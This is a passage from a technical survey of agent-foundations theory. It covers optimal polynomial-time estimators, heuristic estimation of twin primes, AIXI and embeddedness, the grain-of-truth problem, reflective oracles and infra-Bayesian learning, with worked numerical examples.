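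Aaronson acknowledges several gaps in this account. If an agent already has every fast method, it can learn a new one only in the sense of discovering what a method it already has is good for. The agent must also recognize which of its methods apply, because the same question belongs to many families. People find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, for example, but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 can answer at once. Finally, perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take perhaps $10^{60}$ steps, which counts as polynomial because the board never grows. Aaronson replies that results about growing problems are usually a good guide to problems of a fixed size, but concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limiting case where questions grow without bound.

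### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Someone who has no fast method for a question still needs a degree of confidence in each answer. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives the example of a friend who sees the licence plate 7614829 and bets at 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime. This one is odd and is not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the chance by factors of 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 22%. The bet breaks even at 1/11, or 9%, so it is worth taking. (The number turns out to be 271 × 28,099, so the friend wins.)

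To define what makes such an estimate good, Kosoy treats the question as a random draw from many similar ones. For each size $k$, there is a probability distribution over questions $x$. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator $P$ is a program that returns a number for each question in time polynomial in $k$. It is optimal if every other such program $Q$ satisfies

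$$E[(P(x)-f(x))^2] \;\le\; E[(Q(x)-f(x))^2] + \varepsilon(k)$$

where $E$ is the average over questions of size $k$, and $\varepsilon(k)$ is an error that becomes small as $k$ grows. In a strict version of the definition, $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks faster than $1/k^d$ for every $d$. Squared error is a suitable measure because a program that cannot tell the questions apart does best by stating the true frequency of yes answers.

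A second condition is nearly equivalent. Let $S$ be any efficient test that gives each question a score between −1 and 1. The estimator's errors must have almost no correlation with the scores:

$$\bigl|E[(P(x)-f(x))\,S(x)]\bigr| \;\le\; \varepsilon'(k)$$

Suppose a quick test picks out half of the questions, and the estimates for those are too low by 0.1 on average. A program that runs the test and adds 0.1 to those estimates lowers the average squared error by 0.005, so the original estimator was not optimal. Conversely, if some program $Q$ beats $P$, then the difference $Q - P$ is an efficient test that correlates with $P$'s errors. The two conditions differ slightly in strength. A correlation of size $c$ allows an improvement of only about $c^2$, so an estimator within $\varepsilon$ of optimal can still have errors that correlate with an efficient test by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

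### A bit that is hard to compute

Some questions have a definite answer that no fast program can predict better than a coin toss. Kosoy's example uses a one-way function $g$, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. A program is given $g(x)$ and $y$ but not $x$, where $x$ and $y$ are random strings of $k$ binary digits. It has to predict whether $x$ has an odd number of 1s in the positions where $y$ has a 1. If $x$ is 1011 and $y$ is 0110, the relevant digits of $x$ are 0 and 1, so the answer is yes.

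If no two strings have the same value of $g$, the revealed data determine $x$ and therefore the answer, so a coherent reasoner would be certain of it. But finding $x$ by trial and error takes up to $2^k$ attempts, about $10^{30}$ for 100 digits. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that if $g$ is one-way, no fast program can be right noticeably more than half of the time.

An estimator that always returns 1/2 is therefore optimal, with an average squared error of 0.25. If a fast program had an error of 0.24, we could turn its estimates into guesses by answering yes with the probability it gave. The guesses would be wrong with probability at most $\sqrt{0.24}$, or just under 0.49, so they would be right at least 51% of the time. Goldreich and Levin's theorem rules this out for large $k$. The example assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved.

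### How the estimates resemble probabilities

Kosoy shows that optimal estimates obey approximate versions of many laws of probability. If two answers exclude each other, the sum of their estimates is an optimal estimate that one or the other is true, at least for estimators that meet the correlation condition. If two questions are independent in a suitable sense, the product of their estimates is an optimal estimate that both answers are true. For example, with two unrelated hidden strings, the best estimate that both bits are 1 is 1/4.

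To estimate how often the second bit is 1 when the first is, we can divide the estimate for both, 1/4, by the estimate for the first, 1/2. We can also look for an optimal estimator on only the questions where the first bit is 1. Kosoy proves that, in general, dividing produces an optimal estimator for these restricted questions, as long as the condition is not too rare.

The estimates are also calibrated. Among the questions with estimates between 70% and 80%, the share of yes answers can fall outside that range by at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of all questions that get such estimates. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and $\alpha$ is 4%, the margin is 5 percentage points.

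Any two optimal estimators that meet the correlation condition give nearly the same answers on average. For conditional estimates, this agreement extends to questions where the condition is false if an optimal estimator never gives the condition a probability too close to zero. An agent that cannot predict the first hidden bit can therefore have a well-defined estimate of what would be true if that bit were 1, even when the bit is 0. Logical induction has no comparable guarantee about what would follow from a false claim.

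### When optimal estimators exist

Proving that a particular estimator is optimal is usually difficult, because it means proving that no fast program does better. Kosoy's general existence theorems use a weaker version of the definition, in which the estimator also receives a time budget and its excess error has to be small only in a weighted average over budgets.

Every problem has an optimal estimator of this kind if programs may use advice, meaning a short extra string for each size and budget. The advice can be the best short program for that size and budget, but there may be no way to compute this advice.

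An estimator can do without advice if an efficient program can generate random questions together with their answers. This is often possible even when the questions are hard, since anyone who chooses $x$ and $y$ can calculate $g(x)$ and the hidden bit. Kosoy's estimator generates a set of solved examples, runs every short program on them, and applies the one with the lowest squared error to the real question. With a budget of a million steps per run, it tests every program of up to 19 digits on 130,321 examples. That could take more than $10^{17}$ steps, so although the construction shows that an estimator exists, it doesn't show that anyone could use it.

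Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer, and no fast program can work out that answer. For each size, either always answering yes or always answering no is perfect. An optimal estimator must do almost as well as both of these programs at every size, so it must be almost always right, which is impossible for a fast program. The approach therefore gives little help with a question that has no similar questions of the same size to average over.

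The right estimate also depends on where the question came from. In Kosoy's story, the bettor first considers that the friend is no better at mental arithmetic than the bettor and has probably never seen the car. If the friend had waited for a number they knew to be composite, 22% would be a bad estimate. An agent therefore still needs a prior over the processes that might have produced its question.

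### Estimating the number of twin primes

Kosoy's estimator tests programs on examples, which doesn't explain why an estimate should be right. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center instead tried to derive estimates from the structure of a problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. When they know nothing about how $A$ and $B$ are related, they estimate the probability of both as $P(A) \times P(B)$, and they revise the estimate if they find a connection.

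The main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near $x$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln x$. If we treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent, both are true with probability $1/(\ln x)^2$. Summing this over all numbers below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

But the two events are related through small divisors. If $x$ and $x+2$ were unrelated, both would be odd a quarter of the time. In fact, both are odd half of the time, so the estimate should double. Similarly, two unrelated numbers would both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, but $x$ and $x+2$ do so with probability 1/3, which lowers the estimate by a factor of 3/4. Each larger prime makes a smaller correction:

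| Divisors considered | New factor | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,250 |
| 2 | 2 | 12,490 |
| 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 15/16 | 8,780 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 35/36 | 8,540 |
| All primes | – | 8,250 |

The actual number is 8,169, so the final estimate is about 1% too high, which is impressive for a method that doesn't require proving anything about how twin primes are distributed.

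The same rule fails badly for pairs that differ by 1. Before considering any divisors, it predicts about 6,250 prime pairs $x$ and $x+1$ below a million, and infinitely many with probability one. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues explain that the probabilities in such an argument cover only chance variation, not the possibility that the arguer has overlooked something. An agent should therefore not bet at the stated odds unless it has some idea of how often such arguments miss a connection.

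### What a heuristic estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues call a program that would formalize this kind of reasoning a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments, and always returns a best guess. A proof checker, by contrast, gives no verdict until it has a valid proof. They list six properties that a good heuristic estimator should have:

1. Its estimate for a constant is that constant.
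2. Its estimate for a sum is the sum of its estimates.
3. If it sees a proof that a quantity is not negative, its estimate is not negative.
4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
6. Its estimate for a product is the product of its estimates, unless some argument connects the factors.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. For example, an estimator that returns the midpoint of the range that proofs allow can give probabilities that don't add up to 1. If $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, and nothing more is provable about them, it gives a probability of 1/2 to each of the four combinations of values, for a total of 2.

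They don't require every argument to improve the estimate. In the table, the correction for even numbers is valid, but by itself it moves the estimate further from the truth. Someone who wants to mislead can usually do so by choosing which arguments to present, much as they can mislead a computable Bayesian by choosing which theorems to reveal.

A simpler test case is a circuit of logic gates with random inputs, where the task is to estimate how often the output is 1. In a small example like the one Christiano and colleagues use, the inputs are three random bits $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Gate $A$ outputs 1 if $z_1$ and $z_3$ differ and at least one of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is 1. Gate $B$ outputs 1 if $z_1$ and $z_3$ differ and at least one of $z_2$ and $z_3$ is 1. The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of the gates does. Each gate outputs 1 with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so assuming independence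 gives the circuit a probability of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or 47%. The correct value is 25%, because the gates aren't independent: both depend on whether $z_1$ and $z_3$ differ. Using an argument that the two gates output 1 together with probability 1/4 corrects the estimate to 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4.

Combining several connections of this kind is harder. Christiano and colleagues built an estimator that tracks whichever correlations its arguments select, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. This might happen, for example, with three claims of which exactly one is true. Each has probability 1/3, and no two are true together. A natural default is to assume no further correlation among all three, meaning that the average product of their deviations from 1/3 is zero. This gives a probability of −2/27 that all three are true.

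Excluding bad arguments is also difficult. Harald Cramér's model treats the primes as a random set that contains each number $x$ with probability $1/\ln x$. If an arguer could correct this model by proving any property of the primes and then treating them as otherwise random, a careful choice of property would let the arguer reach any conclusion. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose to judge estimators on a large collection of convincing informal arguments, including some that the designers have not seen. A good estimator would reach the accepted answer in each case and keep it when given misleading arguments. They estimate that they could find a convincing argument based on independence for more than 75% of Wikipedia's listed open problems in number theory, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

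If such an estimator existed, it could estimate the probabilities of events too rare to find by sampling. Distinguishing a probability of $2^{-256}$ from $2^{-512}$ by running a circuit on random inputs would take about $2^{256}$ runs, but an argument about the circuit's structure might take only a few lines. The estimator would also update on an argument immediately, whereas a logical inductor would trust arguments from independence only after many accurate predictions based on them.

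### Learning about programs by running them

In 2019 Kosoy suggested Turing reinforcement learning, a way for an agent to deal with programs without a theory of arguments or proofs. The agent learns from rewards and has access to a computer, which it treats as part of its environment. It can ask the computer to run any program for a limited time, and its prior includes the assumption that the computer gives consistent answers.

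The agent's hypotheses can refer to programs without the agent having to run them. For example, a hypothesis might describe the tides as behaving like the output of a certain program and leave the rest of the world undescribed. Kosoy and others later developed the study of such incomplete hypotheses into infra-Bayesianism. The agent decides which programs are worth running and when, whereas in an ordinary Bayesian mixture the designer decides in advance which programs to run.

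Suppose a 20-bit program predicts the tides correctly but takes a day per forecast, while a 200-bit program gives the same forecasts in a second. Under a prior that favours short programs, the agent needs about 20 bits of evidence to learn the short program, but about 200 to learn the long one from the tides alone. It can instead learn the short program from observation, then use its spare time to run both programs on many inputs and discover that they agree. After that, it can use the fast program without the extra observations.

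This is an appealing answer to the problem of hypotheses that are too slow to work through, because the agent learns about their consequences the same way it learns about everything else. However, it was only a sketch, and although Kosoy expected a proof that such an agent earns more reward than an ordinary learner with the same resources, the details had not been worked out.

### Whether an agent needs logic

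Kosoy made the proposal during a debate with Demski about whether a theory of agents should include logic. Kosoy judges an agent by a guarantee about its rewards, such as a limit on its regret relative to a better-informed agent. Predicting well clearly helps an agent earn rewards, but Kosoy saw no similar account of how logic would help. The agent will only ever run programs for a limited time, and Kosoy doubted that reasoning about unlimited runs would have practical benefits that a simpler method could not provide. Kosoy had raised a related concern in 2016. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime can be settled in a known amount of time, but a bet that there are no odd perfect numbers might never be settled, so it is less clear what a probability for that claim means.

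Demski replied that people do estimate the chances of such claims, and a theory of intelligence should explain how. Logical induction is far too slow to be the method people use, but Demski thought it at least clarified what it would mean to make these estimates well. Demski also saw a practical use. An agent could try out ways of reasoning on programs it can run, and learn which ways to trust for programs it can't run. For example, an agent that has worked out the rules of chess should be able to get better at the game by thinking, without playing more games.

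Kosoy agreed that computing time is sometimes the main constraint and thought Turing reinforcement learning could capture this kind of practice. Demski agreed that it would capture some of it. Kosoy also credited logical induction with encouraging a move towards incomplete hypotheses, but did not think logic was the important part.

They also differed about agents that can read each other's source code. Kosoy preferred to study agents that learn to interpret source code by playing many different opponents, rather than proof-searching programs like FairBot. Kosoy also described a game without proofs, in which each player submits a program that can run the other's program and must always have a current answer ready. At each step, the game has a small chance of ending, in which case the current answers count. A program can start with "cooperate", simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's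 latest answer. If the chance of ending is small enough, neither player can gain by switching from this strategy while the other uses it.

Kosoy's approach seems sufficient when an agent can test its beliefs about programs on typical cases. If two programs agree on 1,000 random inputs, they almost certainly agree on more than 99% of inputs of that kind, which is enough for most forecasts. Testing protects much less against a rare input on which a mistake would be very harmful. A proof that the programs always agree would cover that input too. An agent with a computer could search for such a proof by running a theorem prover, and could learn from experience when the search is worth the time.

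## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

A bounded agent is part of the world it models, so its predictions can change the events they predict. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to drawing a map of a road still under construction. If the builders can see the map and want to prove it wrong, no map will be accurate. Few environments are this adversarial, but an agent that deals with other agents faces a milder version of the problem whenever those agents try to predict it. The agent is also smaller than its world, so any prior it can use may lack a full description of that world.

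### AIXI and the worlds it considers

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, extends the universal prior to agents that act. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for these observations and rewards, given the agent's actions. AIXI mixes all the hypotheses whose probabilities are lower semicomputable. It then compares every possible plan, including how it would respond to each observation, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward.

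Suppose a simple agent of this kind has two levers and two steps left. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever either always gives 1, with probability 0.4, or always gives 0, with probability 0.6. With only one step left, the agent would pull the left lever, because the right one has an expected reward of 0.4. With two steps left, it tries the right lever first and switches to the left one if it gets nothing. The expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, compared with 1 for pulling the left lever twice.

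AIXI is not part of any world it considers, because such a world would have to reproduce AIXI's choices, and a hypothesis that makes definite predictions forever has to be computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI, as usually defined, is not even limit-computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite calculation can confirm a tie. Another is that the usual definition includes only futures in which the observations never stop. A version that drops this condition and accepts any action whose value is close enough to the best is limit-computable, but for some universal machines it is still not computable.

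Leaving the true environment out of an agent's hypotheses matters more for its actions than for its predictions. A mixture's regret bound holds even if all its hypotheses are false, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known proofs of good behavior for agents like AIXI assume the true environment is among their hypotheses.

The most direct remedy is to apply the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, so that the agent also predicts its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) show in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this can fail in a world where each observation repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the total probability the agent gives to the correct observations shrinks to zero. If we rescale the forecasts so that they add up to one, the agent eventually learns every deterministic environment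 of this kind, whatever the actions are. Whether it can also learn environments with randomness is an open problem. The failure without rescaling depends on an adversary choosing the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

### Naturalized induction

Solomonoff's version of induction specifies which environments a learner may face, how to score its predictions and how much weight each environment gets. Soares argued in 2015 that nobody knew how to specify any of these for naturalized induction, where the learner is inside its environment:

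- **Environments.** Almost no programs contain a given learner, so it would be strange to test it on all of them. But it is hard to define what it means for a program to contain a learner.
- **Scores.** A learner could improve its forecasts by building a new sensor, or by making its surroundings easier to predict. It is unclear whether either should count as better learning.
- **Weights.** We can't define a preference for simple worlds until we know what counts as a possible world.

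AIXI's environments respond only to the agent's actions, so the framework leaves out cases like Soares's Heating Up game, where the reward also depends on how much the agent computes. In the game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take them all. But the box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's computing gives off too much heat.

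The agent also has to connect a physical description of the world to its own experience. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a proposal to do this with a separate "bridging hypothesis", such as the claim that the agent sees red when a certain circuit in its camera has a high voltage. They doubt that this is the right structure, and note that it is not how we imagine babies learning.

### The grain of truth

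A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the process that generates the data. The term comes from game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if players in an infinitely repeated game have such priors about each other and play optimally given those priors, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

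The grain of truth assumption may be false for a single learner, and it may be impossible to satisfy when several learners predict one another. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each is sure that the other always makes the same choice, and thinks it is heads with probability 2/3. In the first round, Alice plays heads and Bob plays tails, so each becomes certain of the other's strategy. In the second round, Alice plays tails to match Bob, and Bob plays tails again to differ from the heads he expects. Bob considered Alice's switch impossible. She switched because she learned from the first round, and neither player's prior includes an opponent who learns.

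We could add these learning strategies to the priors, but the best response to the longer list is usually a strategy that is not on it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small exception. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players repeat this game and consider only strategies that cooperate until a fixed step or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best response is always another strategy of this type, so the players' priors have a grain of truth. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, destroys this property. An agent that may be facing tit-for-tat can have reason to cooperate again after a defection, which the original strategies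 never do.

Unlimited computing time does not solve the problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers a game of matching pennies between two programs that have access to each other's code. Alice's program wins if both play the same side, and Bob's wins if they differ. If each program runs the other to predict its move, neither ever finishes. Even if they could finish, no definite prediction would be right. If Alice's program were going to play heads, Bob's would predict this and play tails, but then Alice's would predict that and play tails too. A device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs would not help, because it could not predict programs that use the device.

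### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Fallenstein and colleagues' reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program $M$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" $M$ may toss coins, and it may also put questions to the same oracle. If $M$ always stops with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

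- If the probability is greater than $p$, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than $p$, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Let $M$ be a program that queries the oracle on whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - q$.

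If $1 - q$ were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so $q = 1$ and $1 - q = 0$, a contradiction. If $1 - q$ were less than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, so $q = 0$ and $1 - q = 1$, also a contradiction. So $1 - q$ must be exactly 1/2. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, as the last rule allows, and $M$ outputs 1 with probability 1/2. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time. A logical inductor handles similar sentences about its own prices by keeping the price close to the threshold.

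An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. Let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be the expected payoffs of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(1 + u_1 - u_0)/2$ and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2.

In matching pennies, suppose Alice plays heads with probability $a$ and Bob plays heads with probability $b$. The program that Alice asks about outputs 1 with probability $b$, so Alice plays heads if $b$ is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. The program that Bob asks about outputs 1 with probability $1 - a$, so Bob plays tails if $a$ is above 1/2 and heads if it is below. If $a$ were above 1/2, Bob would play tails, so Alice would play tails and $a$ would be 0, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if $a$ is below 1/2, or if $b$ is anything other than 1/2. Both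 players must therefore play heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. So when a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play.

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program could calculate to within 1/3 the probability that the oracle would answer yes to a question about the program itself, and then do the opposite. The program would use no randomness, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

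Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. At stage $k$, their program looks for a table of answers to the first $k$ possible questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and rejects any table that the results contradict. If no table at this stage is a suitable refinement of the previous one, it goes back and tries a different earlier table. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the program goes back to any given stage only finitely often, and the answers converge.

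### Agents that share an oracle

With a reflective oracle, a mixture can be one of its own hypotheses. Leike and colleagues consider all probabilistic programs that can query a particular oracle. Some of these programs may run forever, and the oracle fills in the missing probability. A program that can query the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts, so the mixture is in the class. Such a program can also choose the best action, because the oracle resolves the ties that cause problems for AIXI. Each Bayesian agent of this kind therefore assigns positive probability to the others.

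Putnam's argument does not rule this out. Suppose a program in the class uses the oracle to find and print the digit to which the mixture assigns the lower probability. The program is one of the mixture's hypotheses, so the mixture's forecasts must converge to the program's true probabilities. This is possible only if the forecasts eventually equal exactly 1/2, at which point the program prints random digits.

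The class includes every computable strategy and some that are not computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a suitable oracle, every strategy in the class is limit-computable. It also proves that Bayesian players with these priors approach a Nash equilibrium in any known, computable, repeated game, which the 2016 paper had claimed without a full proof. Earlier theorems by John Nachbar had seemed to rule out such results. One of their assumptions is that for every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions the random one is reasonably likely to take, and the oracle's class does not meet this condition.

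If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth does not guarantee that they will learn to play nearly best responses. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Alice repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while Bob always plays heads. Alice wins two rounds in three and could win them all by always playing heads. Bob could also do better by learning Alice's pattern. But under their priors, both players think any departure from routine would very likely end all future rewards, so neither experiments. Thompson sampling avoids this problem by having an agent repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and act for a while as if that hypothesis were true. If every player does this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches one.

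*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself, and its predictor, the reflective universal inductor, gives simpler universes more weight. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent tends to expect similar agents to behave alike.

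An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about what a copy of itself will choose may cooperate with that copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice as it does with probability 0.9, it expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would treat the copy's choice as fixed, and would defect because that always earns one more point. Philosophers have long disagreed about which of these agents is rational.

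The grades of computability are:

| Agent or device | Grade |
|---|---|
| AIXI, as usually defined | not limit-computable |
| AIXI with nearly best actions and the modified definition | limit-computable |
| Reflective oracle | limit-computable for some oracles, never computable |
| Best responses of Bayesian agents that share an oracle | limit-computable with a suitable oracle |
| Reflective universal inductor | limit-computable with a suitable oracle, not computable |

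The last entry follows from the others. Anything an agent can compute with a limit-computable oracle is limit-computable, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor learns every computable universe.

Wyeth and Hutter consider agents with reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, since a program can keep improving its approximation of such an oracle. But nothing indicates when the approximation is good. The theory removes the contradiction in mutual prediction but does not address logical uncertainty, because the agents still know every consequence of their beliefs. It also requires all the agents to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate agents, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

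### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, represents an incomplete hypothesis as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent scores each plan by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set and chooses the plan with the highest score.

Suppose another agent, too complicated to model, chooses the digits in the odd positions of a sequence, and each digit in an even position repeats the one before it. An ordinary hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the digits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the repeats hold, which puts no constraint on the digits in the odd positions.

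Before each digit, the agent can either take 60 cents or guess, and a correct guess pays a dollar. For even-numbered digits, repeating the previous digit always wins a dollar. For odd-numbered digits, any definite guess might win nothing, and tossing a coin guarantees an average of only 50 cents, so the agent takes the 60 cents. It earns an average of 80 cents a digit without predicting the other agent.

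Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study learning of this kind in a repeated choice. In each round, the learner picks an action, and an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that action. Let $V$ be the average reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

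$$R_T = T\,V - \text{the learner's expected total reward}$$

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives an algorithm whose regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ for a large class of these problems. After a million rounds, the average regret per round is 0.001 times a constant that depends on the problem. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) also considers problems in which actions change the agent's situation. In one of them, a hypothesis gives only a minimum for the average of the reward plus a score for the next situation when the agent takes a recommended action.

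The 2024 result did not guarantee that the algorithm runs quickly, but Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a polynomial-time algorithm achieves nearly the same regret. In this case, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome.

In a simpler version of their method, the learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it considers possible and picks the action with the best worst case in that set. It repeats this action for many rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the set, it enlarges the set. The set starts small, so the learner tends to be optimistic, and it corrects itself when an action does worse than expected. Its regret over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 after a million rounds.

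However, several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. The tractable case is also far simpler than an open-ended world. How much computation infra-Bayesian learning needs in realistic settings is therefore unsettled.

Planning for the worst may also make an agent too cautious. If a machine pays a dollar with a probability somewhere between 5% and 95%, the agent values a play at 5 cents and would rather take a guaranteed 10 cents. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over that range would value a play at 50 cents. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents do better in the worst case, but they are designed to do so, and the result does not answer this objection.

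The regret guarantee limits how much an agent loses through caution, because it holds relative to every true hypothesis in the class. If the odd-numbered digits in the earlier example are all 1s, and the class includes that hypothesis, a learner with this guarantee must eventually earn almost a dollar a digit. The agent stays cautious only about regularities that none of its hypotheses describe. But it still needs at least one true hypothesis specific enough to be useful, because a hypothesis that allows every outcome is always true but guarantees almost nothing.

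Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) applies the approach to naturalized induction. Its hypotheses describe the physical world together with the results of computations, including the agent's own program. The theory defines which computations a given physical world runs, so the agent can find itself in the world without assuming a fixed boundary between the two. But the theory requires that running an additional computation never makes the world worse by the agent's standards, so the agent could not, for example, prefer that a simulation of a person in pain did not run.
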